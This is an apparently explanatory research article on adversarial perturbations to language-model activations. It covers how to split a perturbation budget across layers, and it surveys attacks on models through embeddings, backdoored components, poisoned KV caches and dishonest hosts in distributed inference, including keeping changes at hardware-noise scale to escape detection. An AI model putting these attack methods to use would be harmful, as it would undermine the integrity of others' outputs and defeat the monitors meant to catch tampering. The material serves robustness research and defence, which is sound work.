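# Adversarial perturbations spread across the internal layers of language models

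## What is a perturbation inside a language model, and who could apply one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the numbers in a neural network, chosen to make the network give a wrong or unwanted output. Researchers first found such perturbations in image classifiers, where tiny changes to pixel values can turn one label into another. Text has no pixels, but a language model converts it into long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, and revises them in each layer. Anyone who controls the computation can add a vector to these activations while the model runs. This is an internal perturbation, and it leaves the text and the weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged.

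An attacker with access to several layers can put the whole change into one layer or divide it among many. Dividing it might make each change smaller and harder to spot, or it might waste effort on layers where a change has little effect. The outcome depends on how a change moves through the model.

### One token's path through the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table gives each token a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from several hundred to many thousands. The model keeps one vector for each token position. Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector is a running sum of the embedding and the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden activation at that layer.

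Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, write out one layer of a GPT-style model in two steps. With aᵢ for the incoming vector at position i and bᵢ for the outgoing one:

cᵢ = aᵢ + Attn(LN(a))ᵢ

bᵢ = cᵢ + MLP(LN(cᵢ))

Attn is attention, which brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, rescales the vector to length √d, and then applies a learned scale and offset. After the last layer, a final normalisation and a matrix turn the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

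A perturbation δ can enter at any point of the running sum. Suppose it enters just after some layer, so that the activation changes from h to h + δ, and let u(h) be the update that the next layer adds. The next activation would have been h + u(h). It is now h + δ + u(h + δ), and the difference between the two is

δ + [u(h + δ) − u(h)].

The first term is the original vector, which the running sum carries forward unchanged. The second term is the change in the next layer's output caused by its altered input. The layer after that receives both terms, so its output changes too. In a model with 32 layers, a perturbation added after layer 5 passes through 27 more layers, while one added after layer 31 passes through only one. The perturbation can grow, shrink or change direction along the way.

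Attention also carries the change to later tokens. The model stores intermediate results for earlier positions in a key-value (KV) cache and reuses them for every new token. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, altered the activations of the first few tokens, right after the embedding step, to measure how far this influence reaches. In a 70-million-parameter model, the attack did not seem to weaken over the first 100 or so tokens of intervening text, and beyond that it weakened only logarithmically.

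Normalisation complicates measuring the size of a perturbation. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes normalised vectors as all lying on one ellipsoid, whatever their original length. The next layer's computation therefore depends mainly on the direction of h + δ. A perturbation of length 1 can turn an activation of length 10 by several degrees but can barely turn one of length 200. This is a reason to report relative size, the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the activation it is added to.

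A model with the same weights and input produces slightly different activations on different chips, because the chips add numbers in a different order and round differently. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Blind Spots of Detection* by running three open-weight models on two types of graphics processor. One fifth of the way through each model, the 90th percentile of the relative difference was 0.38% for Gemma, 0.46% for Qwen and 0.88% for Muse. A perturbation of half a percent is thus about as large as ordinary hardware noise, at least at that depth and in the 16-bit format these models use.

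### Norm, gradient and projected gradient descent

A perturbation's length is usually measured by its Euclidean (L2) norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A budget is an upper limit on this length, and it can be set for all layers together or for each layer separately. Unlike the pixels of an image, the entries of an activation vector have different typical ranges, so a plain norm might treat them unevenly. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried a norm that corrected for this and saw no clear difference in their results.

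Within the budget, the attacker looks for the most damaging vector. Write f for the part of the model before the perturbation, g for the part after it, x for the input, y for the correct or desired output and L for a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Casper and colleagues state the search as

maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget. The attacker in this version wants any bad output. An attacker who wants one particular output minimises the loss towards that output instead.

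The gradient makes the search practical. It gives the rate at which the loss rises as each entry of δ increases, and a computer that has the weights can calculate all these rates in one backward pass through the later layers. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient (or against it, to lower the loss), then rescales the perturbation to fit the budget if the step has made it too large.

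An example with two numbers shows both operations. Suppose the budget is 1 and the current perturbation is (0.65, 0.70), which has a norm of about 0.96. If the gradient is (1, 3), the loss rises three times as fast along the second number as along the first. A step of size 0.1 adds (0.1, 0.3), giving (0.75, 1.00). The norm is now √(0.5625 + 1) = 1.25, which exceeds the budget, so the projection divides both numbers by 1.25. The result is (0.60, 0.80), which has a norm of exactly 1.

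The first number ended lower than it began, even though increasing it would raise the loss, because using more of the budget on the second number raises the loss further. The estimated gain in loss (the sum of each entry times its gradient) rose from 0.65 + 2.10 = 2.75 to 0.60 + 2.40 = 3.00. If the gradient stayed the same, further steps would settle at about (0.32, 0.95), which points straight along the gradient and gives a gain of 3.16. When one budget covers all the layers, the same trade-off arises between them.

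In a real model, the gradient changes as the perturbation moves, so PGD takes many small steps. PGD can also stop at a local peak, so a search that finds no harmful perturbation is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

When Shi and colleagues added random vectors the size of hardware noise to their three models, scores on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks stayed close to normal. An attacker gains far more from using the gradient to choose a perturbation's direction than from its length alone.

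### Prompts, embeddings and weights

Someone without access to the activations can still change them by changing the prompt, which alters the embeddings and therefore the activations in every layer. But a prompt attacker lacks fine control. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the choice of one token carries about 16 bits of information, whereas one activation vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each carries 8,192. In Fort's tests on the 70-million-parameter model, controlling one output token required changing about 8 tokens of text, or about 1/24 of one token's activations. Per bit of control, the two attacks came within a factor of two of each other, which suggests that activation attacks are stronger mostly because they control more bits.

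A language model converts text into input embeddings, from which it computes its deeper activations. An attacker who can write to these embeddings can insert vectors that correspond to no word. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimised such vectors with no limit on their size. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which a judge model found the unwanted behaviour, was 100% on all five chat models in their comparison. Two of the five had undergone circuit breaking, a form of training against adversarial attacks. On those two, the prompt attacks with reported results reached at most 23.3% on one and 0% on the other. The gap is very wide, even though the comparison somewhat favours the embedding attack by counting an attempt as successful if any of 20 checks during the optimisation succeeded.

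Jiang and Haghtalab prove that an embedding attack can, in principle, reach almost any internal state of the model. Normalisation bounds the input to attention and to the MLP, so the update u(x) that either adds to an incoming vector x has a maximum length, whatever x is. For any target vector t, the map that sends x to t − u(x) therefore takes a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some point x unchanged, and for that x the output x + u(x) equals t. The result that every target has an input that produces it also holds for stacks of layers and for whole sequences. For a single update, the length of x is at most the length of t plus the maximum length of u. The proof does not give an efficient way to find x.

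Some internal states cannot come from real inputs because a model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many prompts, each of which yields one set of activations, while the space of possible activations is continuous. Casper and colleagues gave an earlier explanation, that the mappings between layers typically leave some states out. This is not true of layers that normalise first, whose mappings can produce every state. Jiang and Haghtalab caution that their theorems assume direct control of the embeddings and do not carry over to prompts.

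Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied whether a prompt can reproduce the activations created by activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations to push it towards or away from a behaviour. They proved that the probability of a steered activation matching the natural activation from another prompt is zero. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of negligible size, and they give weights for which it is not zero. The result covers random directions and those found by the common method of subtracting the average activations of two sets of prompts. Even a direction built to force a match at one token fails to match at the next.

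The accompanying experiments used three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and ten prompts for each steering direction. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations always worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers picked the nearest available token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model then behaved as it does without steering.

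The theorem has limited practical weight because it concerns exact equality. Two untampered graphics processors also fail to produce exactly equal activations, as the hardware measurements above show, but nobody would call their behaviour different. A prompt might bring the model close enough to a steered state to have the same effect, a possibility Mishra and colleagues leave to later work. A prompt can also produce behaviour similar to that caused by steering without reaching the steered state. In another of their experiments, long prompts full of example dialogues made a model comply with harmful requests more often, as steering did, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones.

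Perturbing several layers also lets an attacker create combinations of activations that no input produces, even an input of freely chosen embeddings. In an ordinary run, the model computes the activations at layer 10 from those at layer 5, so a changed prompt or embedding moves the two together. An attacker who writes to both layers can set them independently.

Unlike all of these, changed weights persist, affecting every later request from every user until somebody restores the original file. In one case, however, a change to activations is equivalent to a change to weights. Adding the same vector to every token at one layer has the same effect as adding it to a constant offset in that layer's weights. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes a related method, meant to store a steering effect in the weights as a backdoor,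 a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A perturbation that PGD computes afresh for each prompt has no equivalent constant offset.

### Who has the necessary access

Anyone who holds an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware, read and write every activation, compute every gradient and perturb any set of layers. All the steering and embedding experiments described above used this access. Someone with this access could also retrain the model, so an internal perturbation is one of several options.

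Someone who tampered with another party's serving software would have similar access. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lists what a malicious or compromised provider might do, including running a cheaper model than the customer paid for and altering the results it returns. These are assumptions about how a provider might behave, and they concern whole models and finished answers more than activations. More specific work examines components that operators download and install. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that steering attacks generally require direct access to the inference process or the hidden states. It examines an attack that avoids this requirement by hiding the intervention in a sparse autoencoder, an add-on that breaks activations down into separate features. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) examines a related threat, trojans in steering vectors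 obtained from others.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) tested one variant, a tampered model architecture, in the laboratory on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A trigger in the input switched on a change in a single MLP layer that steered the output. This produced the attacker's target far more often than the untampered model would by chance, though success varied considerably with the layer and the objective. The experiments began with the tampered component in place, so they assume that an attacker could get it into a working service. Some tampered components alter only the text, not the activations directly. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* describes such an attack through the small program that formats a conversation before the model processes it.

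A third kind of access arises when strangers share the work of running a model. Large models do not fit in the memory of consumer graphics cards, so some networks divide the layers among volunteers' machines. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which the user's computer holds the embedding table and the first few layers and sends its activations to servers that hold the rest. Each host is supposed to process the activations it receives and send on the result, but a dishonest host can send different activations instead.

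For some years, designers named this risk without testing it. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), which introduced Petals, a public network of this type, acknowledged that a server might return wrong results to influence other people's outputs. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists made-up hidden states as one possible kind of misconduct, with saving computing costs as the motive. Other studies dealt with reading activations. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), the malicious participant records the activations it receives to reconstruct private prompts, but completes the computation as usual.

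Shi and colleagues credit an earlier attack, ActivationBackdoor, with showing that activation steering can compromise a model's outputs while it runs, though that attack was not explicitly designed to keep the changes small. They added this limit in a laboratory experiment with five hosts. One dishonest host, restricted to changes on the scale of the hardware noise that honest hosts produce, cut task success from between 71% and 98% to an average of about 3%. The experiment shows that a host could make a model's output useless, but not that it could make the model say something specific and harmful within the same limit.

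The attacker in Shi and colleagues' study controls one host, which runs a block of consecutive layers and sends the next machine only one activation vector per token. For later machines, a change spread over that block is therefore equivalent to a single change at the block's end. Spreading detectable from other machines would take several colluding hosts, or one operator with blocks in different parts of the model, and the study tested neither.

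Related results come from decentralised training. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* reports that an adversary who controls one stage could plant a backdoor in the whole model during post-training, and *SENTINEL* (2026) studies how to catch participants who sabotage the activations or gradients passed between stages. Both papers confirm that controlling one stage gives an attacker considerable power, but in training the lasting damage is to the weights.

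Some systems are designed to accept activations from outside. Fort pointed to models that take in retrieved documents as vectors and models that insert encoded images between the text tokens. Whoever controls the retrieval database or the image has some influence over those vectors, which enter at one point near the start of the model. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) describes a privacy system in which the client submits the output of a transformer layer instead of tokens. A dishonest client could submit any state, including one that no text can produce, so the paper proposes that the client also supply a cryptographic proof that a real token sequence produced the submitted state.

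An attacker can reach more layers when AI agents share memory, because the KV cache holds entries for every attention layer. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), a malicious agent passed corrupted cache contents to a coordinating agent, which then gave the attacker's target answer at a rate of 0.312. Text versions of the attack were weaker. The analysis uses 16 records, and a broader measure of harm stayed below the study's threshold, so this is only early evidence that such an attack works.

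An ordinary user of a commercial model has none of this access. The interface takes text and returns text, and the provider keeps weights, gradients and activations on its own machines.

### Why researchers perturb models they already control

In the research literature, developers rather than outside attackers apply most internal perturbations, and they do so to test and train their own models.

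A test with internal perturbations gives the tester more power than a user would have, in order to find failures that a search through prompts might miss. Schwinn and colleagues did not limit the size of their embedding vectors because they wanted to find the model's worst-case behaviour. But there may be no text that causes the same failure. Mishra and colleagues give an example with two versions of Llama-3-8B. On the standard version, a simple prompt attack succeeded at a rate of 0.928 and steering at 0.990. On a version whose developers had trained it against perturbations of its hidden activations, the prompt attack fell to 0.000 while steering still reached 0.910. The steering figures alone would not show how much the prompt attack's success had fallen. The 0.000 comes from a single prompt attack judged by a simple text match, and a stronger prompt might succeed more often. Mishra and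 colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of vulnerability as separate numbers.

Internal tests can also overstate a model's robustness. A budget limits the search to a region around the model's natural activations, but a long or unusual prompt may produce activations outside that region. A model that withstands every perturbation within a small budget may still fail on such a prompt.

Latent adversarial training, the method behind the second Llama version, uses the same search to find the most harmful perturbation, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. Casper and colleagues want models that hold up against unforeseen problems, such as new jailbreaks or trojans, and say explicitly that they do not have in mind an attacker with access to the activations. They perturb activations because a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger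 that way.

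## How should a fixed budget be split across layers in theory?

An attacker who perturbs one layer under a budget only has to choose a direction, but one who perturbs several layers must also decide how large each perturbation should be. For small perturbations, this problem has an exact solution, which depends on the gradient at each layer and on how the budget combines the sizes of the separate perturbations.

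### Three kinds of budget

Write δₗ for the vector added after layer l and rₗ for its Euclidean norm, or length. For perturbations at k layers, the three common limits are:

- **Joint budget:** √(r₁² + … + rₖ²) ≤ ε. The left side is the norm of one long vector, made by placing the perturbations of all the layers end to end.
- **Per-layer cap:** rₗ ≤ c at every layer, with no limit on the total.
- **Sum-of-norms budget:** r₁ + … + rₖ ≤ ε.

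Limits on the norm at each layer, the joint norm and the sum of norms are equivalent when only one layer is perturbed, but they differ a lot across several layers. A perturbation of length 1 at each of 16 layers satisfies a per-layer cap of 1, but its joint norm is 4 and its sum of norms is 16. So if a study compares a 16-layer attack with a single-layer attack at the same per-layer cap, the 16-layer perturbation may be four times as large in joint norm and 16 times as large in sum of norms.

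A per-layer cap is suitable when someone checks each layer against its own threshold. Shi and colleagues' experiment used a similar limit, which kept a dishonest host's changes on the scale of hardware noise. A joint or sum-of-norms budget is suitable when the total matters, for example when a monitor adds up deviations from all the layers.

Token positions raise the same issue. A vector of length 1 added at each of 100 tokens has a norm of 10 if the budget covers all positions together, but only 1 if the budget applies to each token separately.

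### The effect of a small perturbation

Let gₗ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation after layer l, with all the later layers recomputing their outputs. If several small perturbations enter at different layers, then

change in loss ≈ g₁·δ₁ + g₂·δ₂ + … + gₖ·δₖ,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line around the unperturbed run. In this estimate the contributions of the layers simply add up, and a perturbation at one layer has no influence on the value of a perturbation at another. A single backward pass gives the gradients at every layer, so an attacker can use it to estimate the effect of any allocation.

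A perturbation after layer 5 also changes the activations after all later layers. The sum counts these changes once, through g₅, because it has separate terms only for the vectors that the attacker adds.

For a perturbation of fixed length rₗ, the product gₗ·δₗ is largest when δₗ points along the gradient. It then equals Gₗrₗ, where Gₗ is the norm of gₗ. This settles the directions, and the attacker still has to choose the lengths that maximise

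G₁r₁ + G₂r₂ + … + Gₖrₖ.

### The best split under each budget

Under a joint budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to at most ε√(G₁² + … + Gₖ²). The sum reaches that limit when each length is proportional to the gradient norm at its layer:

rₗ = ε Gₗ / √(G₁² + … + Gₖ²).

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) derived this formula for a method that trains a model to keep its safety behaviour when someone later fine-tunes it on harmful data. They limited the combined L2 norm of the perturbations across all layers and expanded the loss to first order, one layer at a time. The best perturbation for each layer is then its gradient multiplied by the budget and divided by the norm of all the layers' gradients joined into one vector. Their proof uses the inequality to bound what any allowed perturbation can achieve, then substitutes the formula to show that it reaches that bound.

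The optimal split gives some of the budget to every layer with a nonzero gradient, even a weak one, because the joint norm adds the squares of the lengths. Suppose the whole budget of 1 is in one layer, and the attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.1 at another layer. To stay within the budget, the original perturbation has to shrink only from 1 to √0.99, or about 0.995. Each further increase of the same size at the second layer requires a larger reduction at the first, and shifting more budget stops strengthening the attack when the lengths are proportional to the gradient norms.

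With per-layer caps, perturbing one layer does not reduce how much another can be perturbed, so the attacker uses the full cap c at every layer and gains c(G₁ + … + Gₖ). The gradients still determine the direction of the perturbation at each layer, but not its length.

Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, give the single-layer version of this result for any norm, or measure of a perturbation's size. The largest first-order change in the loss is the cap multiplied by the dual norm of the gradient, which depends on the norm used for the cap. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, which gives the product cGₗ used above. Park and Lee's method instead limits the largest absolute entry of the perturbation. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the best perturbation moves every entry by the full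 amount allowed. An entry limit of η permits a Euclidean length of up to η√d in a layer with d numbers, so a wider layer can receive a longer perturbation. This matters in image networks, whose layers vary in size, but not in a residual stream, where d is the same at every layer.

Under a sum-of-norms budget, lengthening the perturbation at one layer means shortening it by the same amount at another. Shifting length from a layer with a smaller gradient norm to one with a larger gradient norm always raises the estimated gain, so the estimated gain is largest when the entire budget goes to the layer with the largest gradient norm. It then equals ε times that norm. If several layers tie for the largest norm, any split among them gives the same estimated gain.

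### An example with three layers

Suppose the gradient norm is 12 at an early layer, 4 at a middle layer and 3 at a late layer. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. With a limit of 1 in each case, the estimated gains are as follows.

| Limit and allocation | Length at early, middle and late layer | Estimated gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint budget, best split | 0.92, 0.31, 0.23 | 13 |
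| Joint budget, early layer only | 1, 0, 0 | 12 |
| Joint budget, even split | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 11.0 |
| Cap of 1 at each layer | 1, 1, 1 | 19 |
| Sum of norms, best split | 1, 0, 0 | 12 |
| Sum of norms, even split | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.3 |

The concatenated gradient has norm √(144 + 16 + 9) = 13, so the best joint split uses perturbations of lengths 12/13, 4/13 and 3/13. The gain is (144 + 16 + 9)/13 = 13.

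The best split across layers gives a gain only about 8% larger than putting the whole budget into the early layer. Equivalently, an attacker who needs a gain of 12 can reach it with a joint norm of 0.92 instead of 1. The improvement is small because the early layer is much more sensitive than the others.

Splitting the joint budget evenly does worse than using it all on the early layer. An even split over k layers beats the best single layer only when the average gradient norm, multiplied by √k, is larger than the largest gradient norm. Here the average is 6.33, and 6.33 × 1.73 is about 11, which is less than the largest norm, 12. Spreading a joint budget therefore helps an attacker only if each layer's share is roughly proportional to its gradient norm.

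An even split looks better to an attacker who has a useful direction for each layer but does not know which layer is most sensitive. Picking one of the three layers at random would give an average gain of 6.3, while the even split always gives 11.

The gain of 19 under caps is higher because the perturbation is larger, with lengths of 1, 1 and 1 and a joint norm of 1.73. Scaling it down to a joint norm of 1 gives the even split, with a gain of 11. Under a sum-of-norms budget of 1, the best joint split does worse than the early layer alone. Its lengths add up to 1.46, so they would have to shrink, and its gain would fall from 13 to about 8.9, while the early layer alone still gives 12.

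In the best joint split, the early layer's share is 63% of the summed perturbation lengths but 85% of the summed squared lengths. Only the squared lengths add up to the joint budget, so a paper that reports shares as percentages should state which measure it uses.

### Many equally sensitive layers

Spreading helps most when no layer is more sensitive than another. Suppose k layers all have the same gradient norm G.

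Under a joint budget, each layer's perturbation has length ε/√k. The total gain is k × G × ε/√k = √k Gε, which is √k times the gain from one layer. Under caps, each layer adds cG, so the gain is k times as large. Under a sum-of-norms budget, each layer's perturbation has length ε/k, and the total gain is Gε however many layers the attacker uses. With 16 layers, the gain is multiplied by 4 under the joint budget, 16 under caps and 1 under the sum-of-norms budget. With 32 layers, the factors are about 5.7, 32 and 1.

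The factor of √k appears in a simplified model where the layers pass the running sum forward and their own updates do not react to a perturbation. Vectors added in the same direction at different layers then add up, so four vectors of length 0.5 reach the end as one vector of length 2. A single vector of length 2, added at any one of those layers, would have the same effect on the output. Under the joint budget, the four vectors have size 1 and the single vector has size 2, while under the sum-of-norms budget both have size 2.

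The benefit of spreading a perturbation across layers thus depends on how the budget measures size. In this simplified model, four small perturbations do no more damage than one large perturbation with the same total size. A claim that a multi-layer attack is "stronger at equal budget" means little unless the reader knows which budget was used.

Most cases fall between equal sensitivity and a single dominant layer. Under a joint budget, the advantage of the best split over the best single layer is

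√(G₁² + … + Gₖ²) / (largest Gₗ).

This ratio is between 1 and √k, and its square works as an effective number of layers. In the example, the square is 169/144, or about 1.17, so the three layers together are equivalent to little more than one. Under caps, the corresponding ratio is the sum of the gradient norms divided by the largest. In the example, it is 19/12, or about 1.58, and the maximum for three layers is 3.

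A perturbation spread over k equally sensitive layers can achieve the same effect as a single-layer perturbation while adding a vector only 1/k as long at each layer, whichever budget applies. But the changes accumulate, so in the simplified model the activations after the last perturbed layer differ from those of an unperturbed run by as much as they would after a single large perturbation.

### Relative size

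The calculations so far treat a vector of length 1 as the same size at every layer, which can mislead because activations at different layers have very different norms. *Angular Steering*, a 2025 paper on steering by rotating activations, reports that activation norms rise exponentially with depth in all the models it covers, at different rates even within one model family. It attributes the rise to the repeated additions to the residual stream. Addition alone explains why the norm tends to rise, but not why it rises exponentially. In a model that normalises each layer's input, the size of a layer's update depends mostly on the layer's weights and not on the norm of the residual stream. Exponential growth therefore requires later layers to write larger updates than earlier ones.

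The activation norm can change sharply within a few layers. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, the norm is about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. A perturbation of length 5 would be 6.7% of the activation norm at layer 22 and 2.7% at layer 24.

Their study also shows how easy it is to confuse the units. The researchers applied the same range of steering coefficients at each layer, and the outputs became incoherent at layer 24. They attribute this to the higher activation norm there, which they think made the same coefficients about 2.5 times stronger. This explanation works if the coefficient multiplies the activation norm. But the formula in the paper adds the coefficient times a fixed direction, which would make the same coefficients about 2.5 times weaker relative to the activation.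 Another of their results fits the formula better. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, 46 of the 100 directions tested at layer 36 did not raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points at any coefficient in the range, compared with 2 of 75 at layer 20.

The best absolute strength also differs between models. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steered verb tense and aspect, needed coefficients of 5 to 25 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 to 250 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In both models, the best coefficient tended to increase with depth. The activation norm increased similarly and was generally higher in the Qwen model. The signal for the original tense stayed roughly constant as a fraction of the norm, so overwriting it took a larger vector at deeper layers.

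For these reasons, some authors measure a perturbation by its relative size. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, add a vector whose length is a chosen fraction of the activation's length. They calculate the length separately for each token and try fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They argue that the same absolute strength could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also sets the strength as a fraction of the residual-stream norm at the chosen layer, to compare models of different sizes. It first scales every steering direction to length 1 so that the direction's original length doesn't affect the size of the change.

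Both studies steer at one layer at a time and use relative size to make settings comparable. The same idea applies to a budget that covers several layers. Let nₗ be the activation norm at layer l and sₗ = rₗ/nₗ the relative size of the perturbation there. The first-order gain becomes

(G₁n₁)s₁ + (G₂n₂)s₂ + … + (Gₖnₖ)sₖ.

All the earlier results still hold, with Gₗnₗ in place of Gₗ and relative sizes in place of lengths.

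Suppose the activation norms in the three-layer example are 10 at the early layer, 30 at the middle layer and 40 at the late layer. The gradient norms were 12, 4 and 3, so Gₗnₗ is 12 × 10 = 120, 4 × 30 = 120 and 3 × 40 = 120. In relative units, the three layers are equally sensitive. With a relative joint budget of 1%, putting the whole budget into any one layer gives a gain of 0.01 × 120 = 1.2. The best split is now even, with 0.58% at each layer, and gives 1.2 × √3, or about 2.1. If each layer instead has its own cap of 1%, the gain is 3.6. If the relative sizes must sum to 1%, the gain is 1.2 for every split.

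With the same model and gradients, spreading the perturbation barely helps under the absolute joint budget but helps as much as is mathematically possible under the relative one. The best absolute split makes the early perturbation four times as long as the late one, while the best relative split reverses that ratio, with lengths of about 0.06, 0.17 and 0.23 from early to late.

The result also depends on how fast the norms grow. If the late layer's norm were 160 instead of 40, its relative sensitivity would be 3 × 160 = 480, making it the best single target even though it has the smallest gradient. With a relative joint budget of 1%, perturbing the late layer alone would give a gain of 4.8, compared with about 5.1 for the best split.

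After the last layer, only the direction of the activation matters, so doubling its length halves the gradient and leaves the product Gₗnₗ the same. This is why the example pairs large activations with small gradients. Earlier in the model, the relationship is only approximate, because the length of the running sum also determines the relative weight of later updates.

Perturbations of the same relative size can still have different effects, depending on their direction and the layer. A 1% change along the activation mostly alters its length, which normalisation largely removes, while a 1% change at a right angle turns it. Turning the activation by the same angle may also have very different effects at two layers with similar norms. Unlike relative size alone, the gradient captures these differences for small perturbations.

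### Where the linear estimate breaks down

The formulas use gradients from an unperturbed run. A perturbation at an early layer changes the later activations, and the gradients at the new activations may be different.

Park and Lee analyse how perturbations from several layers combine on their way through a network. They define the accumulated perturbation as the total change that has built up in the activation one layer before the output. If K is the set of perturbed layers, their result is

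accumulated perturbation ≈ sum over k in K of Jₖδₖ.

Here Jₖ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each number in the late activation changes with each number at layer k. Starting at the input, the proof approximates the first layer's response to a perturbation as linear, adds the next perturbation, and repeats this layer by layer up to the late layer. Each step drops terms that contain squares or products of perturbations. The dot product of the result with the gradient of the loss at the late layer is the sum of the gₖ·δₖ terms used above, because multiplying that gradient by the transpose of Jₖ gives the gradient at layer k.

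The result assumes that the perturbations are small enough for the dropped terms to be negligible, and that the layers' second derivatives, which describe how quickly the Jacobians change, are finite. But a finite second derivative can still be very large, and the proposition doesn't specify how small a perturbation must be for the approximation to be accurate. Park and Lee derived the result for a chain in which each layer takes its input only from the previous one, and their main experiments used image classifiers. The result should also hold for a transformer with smooth components, provided the Jacobian covers all the token positions that attention links.

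Spreading a joint budget across more layers makes each perturbation smaller, but together they can produce a larger change at the end and make the first-order approximation less accurate. In the simplified model with k equally sensitive layers, a joint budget of ε gives an accumulated perturbation of length √k ε. The first-order effect grows in proportion to this length, while the leading error grows with its square, kε². When k rises from 1 to 16, the estimated effect becomes 4 times as large and the error 16 times as large. If each layer has its own fixed cap instead, these factors are 16 and 256.

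Suppose an accumulated perturbation of length s raises the loss by s − s²/4, so that added length has less effect as the perturbation grows. With a joint budget of 1, one layer gives s = 1 and a gain of 0.75, while four layers give s = 2 and a gain of 1.0. The gain therefore rises by one third, whereas under the linear estimate it would double from 1.0 to 2.0. Sixteen layers could reach s = 4, but the gain there is zero, so the attacker would do better to leave half the budget unused. Curvature can also help the attacker. If the loss rose by s + s²/4 instead, going from one layer to four would raise the gain from 1.25 to 3.0, which is more than the doubling under the linear estimate.

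The error is likely to be large in the layers where the estimated gain is largest. To estimate the error, Park and Lee approximate the matrix of second derivatives by the outer product of the gradient with itself, which makes the second-order term half the square of the first-order term. For the early layer in the example, with a gradient norm of 12, a perturbation of length 0.01 has a first-order term of 0.12 and a second-order term of about 0.007. At length 1, the terms are 12 and 72, so the first-order estimate is useless. The gains in the table are best read as ratios between allocations, which hold for budgets much smaller than 1.

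Training also affects how far the linear range extends. Park and Lee plotted the loss of several CIFAR-10 image classifiers within the same attack radius. The loss was almost perfectly linear along the adversarial direction when they used their training method, which perturbs hidden layers, but highly non-linear near the training examples when they used two faster methods that perturb only the input. A formula that predicts the best split well in one network may therefore predict it poorly in another of the same size.

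Normalisation limits the effect of large perturbations. If an activation has length 10, adding a vector of length 10 at a right angle turns it by 45 degrees and increases its length to about 14. Adding the same vector again at a later layer turns the activation by only another 18 degrees. The linear estimate assigns both vectors the same effect, but the first has already produced much of the possible rotation and lengthened the activation, which reduces the effect of the second. Adding more vectors in that direction cannot turn the activation more than 90 degrees from its original direction.

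Output probabilities also saturate, even when the scores behind them respond linearly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies a simplified model in which steering changes every token's score in proportion to the steering strength. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, because probabilities must sum to 1 and the few tokens that the steering direction favours most eventually take nearly all of the total. The overall probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

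The proof assumes that each concept has its own separate set of tokens, that each context contains only one concept, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. None of these holds exactly for a real language model. The researchers also tested their predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to modern ones, and report that the results supported the theory. The analysis covers steering at one point in the model, but it implies that when a perturbation is spread across k layers, a √k gain in the linear estimate does not mean a √k gain in attack success rate. For example, if four layers double the effective push, the probability of the target behaviour may hardly change on a flat part of the curve but may jump on the steep part.

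PGD partly addresses this problem because it recalculates the gradients at every step with all current perturbations in place. If an early perturbation makes a later layer more sensitive, the next steps give that layer a larger share of the budget. The final split may then differ considerably from one based on the initial gradients.

The choice of budget also affects each projection. Under a joint budget, projection multiplies all the perturbations by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Under caps, it shortens only the perturbations that exceed their own limit. Under a sum-of-norms budget, it subtracts the same length from every perturbation and removes any that would fall below zero. For example, lengths of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 exceed a budget of 1 by 0.5, so the projection subtracts about 0.17 from each and leaves 0.73, 0.23 and 0.03. Repeated projections tend to remove the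 weaker layers, in line with the linear result that concentration is best.

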